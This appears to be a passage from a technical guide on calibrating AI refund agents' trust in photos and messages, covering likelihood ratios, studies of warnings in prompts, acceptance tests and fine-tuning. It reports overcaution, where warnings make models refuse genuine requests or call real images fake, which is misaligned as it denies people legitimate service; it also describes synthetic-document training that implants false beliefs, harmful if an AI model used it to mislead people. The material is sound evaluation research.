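ratio if the record is present = 0.10 / 0.005 = 20

ratio if the record is missing = 0.90 / 0.995 = 0.90

Both ratios favour the photo being authentic. The next table shows how they change as more authentic photos carry a record, for an agent that starts at 75%.

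| Authentic photos with a record | Ratio if present | Ratio if missing | Confidence if present | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.90 | 98% | 73% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 99.7% | 60% |
| 90% | 180 | 0.10 | 99.8% | 23% |

When 10% of authentic photos carry a signed record, a record is strong evidence that a photo is authentic, but a missing record is very weak evidence of forgery. Given 1,000 photos, 20 of them fabricated, an agent that treated every missing record as proof of forgery would reject all or nearly all of the fakes, along with 882 of the 980 authentic photos.

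At 90%, a missing record is real evidence of fabrication, but not proof. The same agent would reject 98 authentic photos along with the 20 fakes, so about five out of six rejections would be wrong.

The weight of a missing record depends on the share of photos that still have a record when they reach the agent. If 25% of customers' phones sign photos and 40% of the records survive the upload, the share is 10%. If the shop's own app removes every record, a missing record has a ratio of exactly 1 and the agent should ignore it. Developers should keep these numbers in a setting they can update, because a model that learned in 2026 to ignore missing records would be wrong if nearly every camera later signed photos.

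Watermarks work the other way round, because finding one is evidence that AI was involved. Suppose a checker finds a mark on 40% of synthetic images and on no real ones. Finding nothing then favours authenticity by

1 / (1 − 0.40) = 1.67

That raises the agent's confidence from 75% to 83%. This is probably still too high for refund photos, since cheats can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If only 10% of the fabricated photos in the queue had a watermark, the ratio would be 1.11 and the agent's confidence should rise only to 77%.

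### Stolen keys, photographed screens and false readings

The value of a camera record depends heavily on the share of fakes that have one, which can rise suddenly. In 2025, people learned that a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera let someone combine an inauthentic image with an authentic one and still get a valid signature, according to the encyclopedia entry *Content Credentials*. Nikon revoked the certificates. A stolen signing key, or a certificate issued to the wrong person, would have a similar effect. If such a failure raised the share of fabricated photos with a trusted record from 0.5% to 5%, the ratio for a record would fall from 20 to 2.

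Someone can also display a fake image on a screen and photograph it with a signing camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat screen.

Staged damage limits how much a record can add. In the parcel case, a convincing photo had a ratio of 3 (90% of honest claimants against 30% of dishonest ones). If all the dishonest claimants' photos were generated, a trusted record would raise this to 3 × 20 = 60. But suppose one in ten of them shows a box the claimant really crushed, and that dishonest claimants' phones sign photos as often as anyone else's. Then 9% of honest claimants send a signed photo (90% × 10%), compared with 0.435% of dishonest ones, of whom 0.135% send generated photos (27% × 0.5%) and 0.3% send staged ones (3% × 10%). The ratio for the claim is about 21. Even if no generated photo had a record, the ratio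 would be only 9 / 0.3 = 30.

Watermark checkers occasionally detect a mark that isn't there. With the earlier 40% share and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a queue of 980 authentic and 20 fabricated photos would produce about eight correct detections and one false one. If only one photo in 1,000 were fabricated, most detections would be false. Someone could also forge a mark on a real photo to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues suggest guarding against this by also comparing the photo with stored fingerprints of images the generator made.

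### Customers whose cameras don't sign

As signed records become common, honest people without them will find it harder to be believed. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers need a paid licence to share Sony's proof of capture. Pixel 10 was the first phone to attach Content Credentials to photos from its built-in camera app, so many people with older or cheaper phones can't produce these records. Others may remove the records, for example to hide when they photographed an abusive employer.

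In the calculation above, the agent's confidence in an honest customer without a record falls from 73% to 23% as records spread, although neither she nor her phone has changed.

Part of this error comes from applying an average to a customer it doesn't fit. If the agent knows that a customer's phone can't sign photos, a missing record should have a ratio of about 1, because her authentic photos would never have a record. A cheat could falsely claim to own an old phone, so the shop would need better evidence than the claim, such as years of orders from the same device.

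For now, a shop can approve claims faster when they come with a trusted record and ignore a missing one, since the absence should lower its confidence by only two points. If records become common enough for their absence to matter, customers without one will need another way to prove a claim, such as returning the goods or having the courier inspect the box.

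## Warning a model about fakes without making it distrust everything

The easiest way to make a refund agent warier is to add a sentence such as "Photos may be AI-generated, so be sceptical" to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. But that warning applies to every photo, whether a new account or the courier sent it. Models already differ widely in how readily they call images fake, and some flag a lot of genuine news as fabricated, so a warning that corrects one model could make another worse.

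### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

Telling a model to look more closely helps only if the model uses what it sees. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests this with invented workplace group chats in which a senior figure, an outside institution, an analyst and a third-party reference each estimate the same number. The chats are about customer retention, returns on advertising or how common a disease is. In the most revealing trials, the analyst disagrees with the other three sources.

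The researchers varied the statistics behind the analyst's estimate and kept the description of the method the same. In one impossible version, the analyst reported 75% retention among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times wider than the one reported. The researchers then measured how far the model followed the analyst:

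weight on the analyst = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

A weight of 0 means that the model ignored the analyst, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's number.

When the six models reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, they caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They were less reliable at catching an implausible correlation in the disease data, and they rarely caught an impossible p-value in the advertising data, which takes specialist knowledge to spot. In the group chat, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

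Models sometimes identified the problem and used the number anyway. In one retention chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the analyst's interval as "suspicious" in its reasoning, then estimated 52% to 55%. The analyst had said 49% and the other estimates averaged about 82%, so the model put a weight of 0.82 to 0.91 on the analyst's figure.

The same thing happens when models act. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same invented organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for passwords or payments and 117 gave wrong schedules, places or procedures. Five models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice said, and the model had simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars. The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices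 they had rated 3 or lower.

Obedience to the user explains part of this. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, instead of requesting the action, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. By contrast, rewriting the false notices to look more like scams lowered their credibility by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Some of the actions may also have been reasonable, since following a doubtful notice about a meeting room usually risks less than paying a doubtful bill. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the other false notices.

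Asking for a credibility rating acted as a mild warning. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A developer who tests an agent by first asking whether it believes each message will therefore overestimate the agent's safety in normal use.

### What a warning does to genuine evidence

Pradhan and Goley tried three warnings in the system prompt. A general request to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect on how much weight the model gave to impossible statistics. A request to check whether each source's statistics were consistent had more effect. The most specific warning was a checklist of exact checks, such as the width of a confidence interval. A developer would have to know the flaw in advance to write such a list, so it shows the most that a warning could plausibly achieve.

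The table gives the weight on the analyst without a warning and with the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
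| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |

Opus 4.5's trust in impossible statistics fell by 0.39, but its trust in valid ones also fell by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". Their numbers support a milder conclusion, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost hardly any trust in valid ones. Some of Opus 4.5's lost trust in valid statistics could also have been a correction, since an analyst who contradicts three other sources may not deserve a weight of 0.68 even with valid statistics.

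A practical alternative is to have the model check each source in a separate conversation before it combines them, since the models did much better with one source at a time. The prompt should specify a flaw to look for, such as an interval too narrow for the sample, because all six models also criticised every valid claim when asked for a general review.

The downside of a warning is easier to judge in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment, because an assistant should normally carry out a genuine request. They added a short warning about misleading messages and again had the models rate each notice first.

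| Model | False notices acted on | Genuine notices acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash became much safer and much less useful. If we count a refusal as calling the notice fake, its d′ went from 1.78 to 1.43, while its criterion, c, moved from 0.34 to −0.76. The drop in d′ could be chance, but there is no sign that the model's actions became more discriminating. By the same calculation, d′ also fell in Llama and both Gemma models. (Qwen3 acted on every genuine notice, so its d′ is undefined.)

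The warnings did improve how well the models' credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones, with AUC gains of 0.02 to 0.20 across the warnings tested. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the warning worked. Longer warnings with examples of misleading messages reduced harmful actions no more than the short one did.

In a separate test of ratings alone, several added messages, including one unrelated to misinformation, moved Llama's c by about 0.3 and its AUC by less than 0.005. On GPT-OSS-20B, warnings and examples moved c by 0.34 to 0.38 and raised AUC by less than 0.035. This test is weaker evidence than the one with notices because it compared AI-written stories with official guidance, and low discrimination is hardly a failure when both sets are mostly true. Two people audited 150 of the stories and found 114 true and none verifiably false.

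### Putting a limit on doubt

Prompts work best when they tell a model both when to start doubting and when to stop. In *Cognitive Inception*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first told GPT-4o to treat every picture and video as AI-generated. The model then described more of the visual flaws that people had identified in the fakes, but it also called at least 99% of the real items fake.

They therefore added a second step. GPT-4o lists reasons why an item might be fake, and a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, challenges each reason and marks it valid, invalid or undecided. If a reason is undecided, GPT-4o looks again. If at least one reason survives, the system calls the item fake. The table compares this method with simply asking GPT-4o for a verdict, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

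| Test set | Real items accepted | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, hard videos | 99% → 92% | 19% → 56% | 1.45 → 1.56 |
| Forensics-Bench, videos | 95% → 92% | 55% → 84% | 1.77 → 2.40 |
| Forensics-Bench, images | 98% → 51% | 56% → 86% | 2.20 → 1.11 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose on all three sets. On the first, the two models together were mostly just more likely to label an item "fake" than GPT-4o alone. On the images, they were much worse at telling real from fake, and accuracy rose from 69% to 76% only because 70% of the images were fake. In a queue with 5% fakes, the same error rates would have lowered accuracy from 96% to 53%.

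The second row shows a real improvement over the plain question. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, without mentioning scepticism, also helped on those videos. With that prompt, it accepted nearly all the real ones and caught 59% of the fakes, which might be the better choice for a shop that receives few fakes.

A reminder can also limit doubt. The playbook in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a summary of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, found in 214,646 fact-checked claims. The researchers gave it to GPT-4o-mini with a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. The model then answered as various simulated Americans, rating 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its cutoff, on a scale from 1 to 7.

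With the full briefing, the model's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and its average rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63, so the briefing didn't cause blanket distrust. AUC rose from 0.682 to 0.812. A simple prompt to think about accuracy didn't help.

The reminder mattered most for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it received the list of strategies without the reminder, its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its belief in false ones did not. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had with no briefing.

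An important limit of these results is that GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may have helped the models recognise GPT-4o's persuasive style, in which case it would help less against a dry, well-written lie. A good follow-up would add true claims written to persuade and false claims written like a news agency report.

### Warnings given to people

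Research on people has found similar side effects. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong who were shown social media posts with fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts made people doubt true statements more, and many also lowered belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. In the United States, only fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true from false.

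Hoes and colleagues point out that people see far more true news than false news, so a small increase in general doubt can do more harm than good. In their American results, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false statements by 0.142 points on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.125. If each lost point matters equally, this coverage does more good than harm only when at least 47% of what people read is false. For fact-checks that name the person who made the claim, the threshold is 23%.

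Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, tested training on 750 people in Lahore, Pakistan. A three-minute video about fake news had no significant effect. Adding feedback on each person's earlier mistakes improved recognition of fake news by 0.14 standard deviations. Recognition of true news fell on average, but not significantly. After the training, women tended to call both true and fake stories fake, while men became better at telling them apart.

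Tips about images may work better, although it is uncertain whether they also make people distrust real images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025), Americans who saw examples of common AI errors caught 74% of fake images, compared with 61% in an untrained group. They accepted 80% of real images, compared with 84% in the untrained group. The researchers conclude that the tips did not increase scepticism, but their test for "no meaningful change" was inconclusive. The data are consistent with anything from a small gain on real images to a loss of about nine points. Two weeks later, the improvement on fakes was no longer significant.

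Some of the doubt in such studies may come from their design. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that people can become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. It also cites a meta-analysis in which training people to recognise manipulation improved their discernment overall. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with 749 people, the playbook didn't lower belief in true claims, but its average benefit was not significant.

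The effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States had disappeared a week later. The effect of a warning in a system prompt doesn't fade this way, because the warning is present in every conversation. A badly judged one will therefore keep harming honest customers until somebody removes it.

### Helping liars dismiss real evidence

Too much doubt also helps people who want to dismiss real evidence as fake, like the president in Rini's example who disowns the incriminating tape. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the *liar's dividend*.

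A denial should usually carry little weight, because guilty people deny things too. Suppose an innocent politician would always call a fake recording fake, and a guilty one would call a real recording fake 90% of the time. The denial then multiplies the odds that the recording is real by 0.9, so a model that was 90% confident in the recording should fall only to 89%. A guilty politician benefits much more from the denial if a warning about fakes makes the model treat it as confirmation of its suspicions.

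In a refund dispute, a dishonest seller can claim that a customer's real photo of a crushed box is AI-generated, and a platform's AI agent that has just read a warning about such fakes may agree. Testers should therefore include real photos that someone has falsely called fake.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write general rules for their models. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, says the company might provide more specific guidelines on topics such as how to weigh search results of differing reliability. Anthropic may use some of its guidelines in training without publishing them widely. The constitution also warns against excessive caution, including needless disclaimers and unfounded assumptions of bad intent, which make Claude less useful. It treats the risks of such caution as no less real than the risk of harm. A refund agent that suspects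 every customer would have these faults.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks models to try to avoid factual errors, to express uncertainty and to give users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" settles which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Whose factual claims to believe is a separate question, since a customer with every right to ask for a refund may still have sent a fake photo.

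Principles this general leave a lot to the developer of each product. An agent could follow the rule literally by "expressing uncertainty" about every photo, which wouldn't help anyone. It would be better for the developer to tell a refund agent which photos need more care, roughly how many of them are fabricated, what to check, and what doesn't count as a sign of fraud. For example, the developer could tell it that about one in ten photos from new accounts is fabricated, that courier photos almost never are, and that neat lighting isn't evidence of fraud. The developer has to test whether a given model follows such an instruction accurately.

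### Adjusting the odds when fakes become more common

If the only thing that has changed is how common fakes are, arithmetic can replace the warning. Suppose a system already gives each photo a probability of being fake, and that those probabilities were calibrated when the base rate was lower. Then

new odds of fake = old odds of fake × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The system's old odds are the old base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence it used from the photo. Dividing by the old base-rate odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the new base-rate odds gives the updated odds.

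Suppose a system judged a photo 5% likely to be fake, or odds of 1:19, when 1% of photos were fake. If 10% of photos are now fake, the base-rate odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. The photo's odds of being fake rise by the same factor, to 11:19, or about 37%.

| Chance of being fake at a 1% base rate | At a 10% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 50% | 92% |

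Photos that looked clean remain mostly trusted, while doubtful ones become much more suspect. The order of the photos from least to most suspicious stays the same, so the adjustment changes the criterion but not discrimination. This shows that extra suspicion of real photos is sometimes correct. It is a mistake when it exceeds what the base rate justifies, or when it spreads to photos from couriers although only claimants are sending more fakes.

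Ordinary software should do this calculation, because models made poor use of source accuracies stated in a prompt and may also handle a stated base rate poorly. The developer also needs to know which base rate the original probabilities assumed. If those probabilities were calibrated, their average over a large, ordinary batch of photos from that time gives a good estimate.

The adjustment fails if the fakes have improved, because the likelihood ratio has changed too. Suppose the photo in the example looked suspicious because of a garbled shipping label, which used to be about five times as common in fakes as in real photos. If new generators garble labels no more often than a blurry phone camera does, the label is no longer evidence that the photo is fake, and the chance that it is fake is the base rate of 10%, not 37%.

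Flawless photos cause the opposite error. Suppose half of real photos look flawless but only 5% of old fakes did. At the old base rate, a flawless photo had a 0.1% chance of being fake, which the formula raises to 1.1%. If 40% of new fakes look flawless, the correct figure is 8.2%. An agent using the formula alone would accuse some honest customers with blurry labels and trust the best fakes far too much.

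Better generators often make fakes more common and more convincing at the same time, so a shop needs to measure hits and false alarms again on recent fakes, calculate new likelihood ratios from the results, and combine those ratios with the new base rate.

### An acceptance test

Before adopting a warning, or any other correction, a developer should test the agent with and without it on a set of fabricated items and a set of authentic ones. Both sets should cover the same kinds of evidence and the same channels. The authentic set should include awkward cases, such as blurry photos, surprising news from after the model's training cutoff, and real evidence that someone has called fake. The agent should do its normal job during the test, without first rating each item, and should see each item several times because its answers may vary.

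The costs of the two errors then set the threshold for acting. An agent should refuse an item, or ask for more evidence, when

probability of fake > cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong acceptance)

If accepting a fake is five times as bad as refusing a real item, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The photo in the base-rate example was below that threshold at 5% and is above it at 37%.

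The same costs decide whether a correction passes. With f as the share of items that are fabricated, the correction is worthwhile if

f × extra fakes stopped × cost of accepting a fake > (1 − f) × extra real items refused × cost of refusing a real item

Here "extra fakes stopped" means the change in the percentage of all fakes that are stopped, and "extra real items refused" means the change in the percentage of all real items that are refused. In Kanaan and colleagues' results, the warning given to Gemini 3.6 Flash fails, while a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B passes. They trained the Llama model to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested it on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. The calculation assumes that 10% of notices are false and that acting on a false one does five times as much harm as refusing a genuine one.

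| | Gemini with a warning | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|
| False notices acted on | 29% → 7% | 77.5% → 27.3% |
| Genuine notices acted on | 89% → 48% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Harmful actions prevented per 1,000 notices | 22 | 50 |
| Genuine actions lost per 1,000 notices | 369 | 8 |
| Gain, in units of one wrong refusal | 22 × 5 = 110 | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| Loss, in the same units | 369 | 8 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

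Gemini's warning would pass at this base rate only if a harmful action were at least 17 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If half the notices in the inbox were false, a ratio of 1.9 would be enough. The warning could therefore be useful for a folder of suspected scams but do more harm than good in an ordinary inbox.

The trained Llama passed the test when it rated each notice before acting, as in the main experiment. Without that step, it still acted on 70.9% of the false notices, and the results varied a lot between training runs. A developer whose agent doesn't rate messages first would have to run the test again without ratings.

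The test also needs enough authentic items to detect whether the warning makes the agent wrongly refuse more of them. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses about 10% of authentic items both with and without the warning. With about 200 authentic items in each condition, the developer could rule out an increase of five points with 95% confidence. Ruling out an increase of one point would take about 4,900 per condition, or fewer if the agent judges the same items with and without the warning. Even a one-point increase can matter. If 1% of claims are fake, it means wrongly refusing 99 more honest customers for every 10,000 claims, nearly as many as the 100 fakes.

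Developers should also break the results down by channel and customer type, because one group may suffer most of the harm, as the women in Lahore did.

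## Changing a model's trust through training

Unlike prompts and retrieval, fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's own habits. The Llama model that learned from paired false and genuine notices passed the acceptance test, so fine-tuning can be worthwhile. But training can also go wrong in ways that a prompt can't, and it helps to know how a model comes to trust one source more than another.

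### Two random tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), introduced the idea that ordinary training can teach a model whom to believe. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases such as "xyz" and fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

1. *Learning which tag is reliable.* The model saw statements linking an alias to a person and, in separate examples, questions and answers about the alias. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. Statements with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. If one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Statements with the unreliable tag never fitted them.
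2. *Learning new statements.* The model saw statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the statements tagged reliable more often than those tagged unreliable. The second stage did not reward this difference, and the tags had no meaning before the first stage. Training had changed how much the model learned from later text, an effect the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*.

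The researchers suggest a mechanism based on how each training step adjusts the model's parameters. After the first stage, the adjustment from a reliable-tag statement was closer in direction to the adjustment from the matching questions and answers, so learning the statement also taught the model some of the answers. They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete.

The effect was small but statistically clear. Among the Pythia models in the main experiment, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters, but the researchers also found a weak version in a far smaller model trained from scratch on a simpler task. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement. In one test, the model did better on statements with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this. One possibility is that the first stage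 mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag and added little trust in the reliable one.

A tag's reputation can also outweigh a statement's accuracy. When each tag matched the statement's accuracy about 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong statements with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as a kind of inference, in which the model uses earlier training data to work out that a source is reliable. Evidence from realistic documents is less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of documents supporting a false claim, in versions that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The citations made no difference to how strongly the models believed the claim. However, the documents all agreed with one another, and that much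 repetition may have left little room for a source's reputation to affect belief.

These experiments also concern what a model learns during training. A refund agent instead receives photos and messages in its input, and it may weigh sources differently there.

### Training with web addresses attached

A real web page's address can serve as a tag, but developers usually remove it before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

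A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned what sort of text follows each address, which is different from learning which site to trust. A model could imitate both sites perfectly and still give them equal weight when they disagree about a fact.

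When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the model learned just as fast. It evidently needed only a marker of which pages came from the same place, not a recognisable name such as Wikipedia's. They suggest that the model may learn which groups of pages are useful and rely on them more, or that it may simply organise what it reads without tracking quality. The result with random strings doesn't show which explanation is right, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random tags, and their model still learned to trust some tags more than others.

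Later work has narrowed the benefit:

- In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training with 60 billion by attaching full addresses. The gain appeared when the test prompt included five worked examples but not when it included none. They couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' recipe. Rough scores for a page's educational quality didn't help.
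- In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that much finer quality scores worked about as well as addresses, but using both added nothing. The scores measure how educational a page is, and a clear lesson can still be wrong.
- In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages and labelled half the training texts with the grammar behind them. Given five symbols and no label, a model trained without labels completed 81% of sequences correctly, while one trained with full labels completed none. Given 50 symbols, they were about equal.

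If the last result carries over to real text, a model trained on text with addresses might be worse at judging a customer's two-line message of unknown origin.

Some developers already train this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose training texts began with their content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such information in news articles. It also suggests adding publication dates, which could help a model distinguish answers that were right in different years. A date could also show the model that a 2005 article about the reliability of photographs describes conditions that no longer hold.

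These studies mainly tested general knowledge, prediction or control over the model's writing. Testing whether addresses improve judgement of sources would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes addresses, then giving both a test like Learn2Discern. Addresses alone may not be enough. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models seldom see several documents on the same subject together during training, so they get little practice at choosing between them.

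### Documents marked as false

Experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that labelling fakes as false would do little to help a model learn to recognise them. A developer might, for example, collect thousands of fakes, write "this is false" at the top of each and train the model on the result.

In one study of *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model wrote about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents for each of 24 false claims, treating the claim as true. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model came to treat most of the claims as true, used them in practical tasks and defended them in arguments. It held claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, less firmly.

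The researchers then tried several ways of telling the model that the material was false.

| What they added | Effect on plausible false claims | Effect on absurd ones |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence at the top saying the document was synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| The same sentence and a list of the false parts | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| An instruction to pretend the claim was true, above documents | Weaker belief on one test | No belief |
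| An instruction to pretend the claim was true, in chats | No belief | No belief |

The model understood the labels, and when the researchers asked whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. But as with the impossible statistics in the group chats, it could identify a problem and still not use that knowledge.

This probably happens because training rewards the model for predicting each word of the document, and making the false claim more probable helps it do that, whatever the first line says. An instruction to pretend lets the model predict the words by playing a part instead. The researchers think that training then changes the part rather than the model's usual beliefs. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer held the false belief.

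This is a problem for training on labelled fakes, but the experiment was extreme. Models usually came to believe a claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it. Five thousand fake refund requests about 5,000 different parcels probably wouldn't convince a model that any one parcel arrived crushed. The danger is that the model will believe something the fakes have in common, such as a rumour about one courier that a thousand of them repeat.

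The safer approach is to put the fake in the model's input and train the model only on its response. It then learns to answer "this invoice has been altered" without having to learn to write the invoice. Slocum and colleagues found support for this in another experiment, in which they trained a model on chats that repeated a false claim. The model believed the claim less strongly when it wasn't trained to predict the user's messages.

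In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted models to believe false claims so that safety researchers could see how the models would behave if the claims were true. They found that training a model on documents about one false claim made it worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. This would be a serious side effect for a developer trying to improve a model's sense of what is real.

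Their own method avoided most of this damage. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, and put each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt. They included some true claims so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. At the lowest of three learning rates (the size of each training step), the model believed a claim only when it was in the tag. At the two higher rates, it also believed claims in conversations without the tag. Context can therefore keep a false belief from spreading, but the developer has to check that it does.

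### Four ways to update a model

A developer could try to correct out-of-date trust with any of four kinds of training.

| Update | What it changes | Cost | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer training text with dates attached | General knowledge, including how people now write about evidence | A new training run or a long continuation of the old one | Brings in unlabelled fakes as well as exaggerated warnings about them |
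| Synthetic documents describing how common fakes are | What the model believes about the rate | $16 to $80 to write 40,000 documents, plus training | The model may raise the subject where it doesn't belong; the rate goes out of date |
| Examples pairing fabricated and authentic items | What the model does with an item | Collecting and checking thousands of items | The model may learn quirks of the examples |
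| Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule | The probabilities the model states | The same items, plus many trial answers to each | Stated probabilities may improve while actions don't |

Training on newer text is the least precise of these methods. Developers will do it anyway to keep a model's knowledge current, but they can't predict whether it will raise or lower the model's trust in a claimant's photo.

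Training a model on synthetic documents can make it bring up the implanted subject where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions, a model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS could mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. A refund agent with the same problem might mention fraud to a customer who only wanted a delivery date. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the effect, and so did starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model didn't have to predict. It's also unclear how well the method would work for teaching rates, such as the share of photos that are fabricated. The experiments implanted claims about events, science and everyday facts, and a model that believes 10% of photos are fabricated may still not give each photo the right weight.

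Paired examples are the best place to start for an agent with a definite job, because they train the behaviour that matters. Their main weakness is narrowness. Ahdritz and Kleiman expect it to be hard to teach models better trust without fitting them to one framing or one list of sources.

Reinforcement learning lets a model try out answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It is useful when the model has to reason or search before it answers, but may be unnecessary otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that when the correct labels are known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less random variation.

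### A score that penalises blanket distrust

With either method, the scoring rule affects whether the model learns to report its doubts accurately. Suppose the model earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It gains nothing by reporting its doubts accurately, and in a queue where 5% of photos are fabricated, it can earn 95% of the maximum by calling every photo real. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that models trained on such rewards will become overconfident.

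The *Brier score* measures the stated probability instead. If the model gives a probability q that an item is fabricated, and o is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, then

Brier score = (q − o)²

Lower is better. *RL-ARC* (2026) defines it for a whole set as the average of these squared errors. It is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a model does best on average by stating the true probability. If a share p of similar items are fabricated, the expected score is

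p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so the score is lowest when q = p. Too much suspicion raises the score as much as too little suspicion by the same amount.

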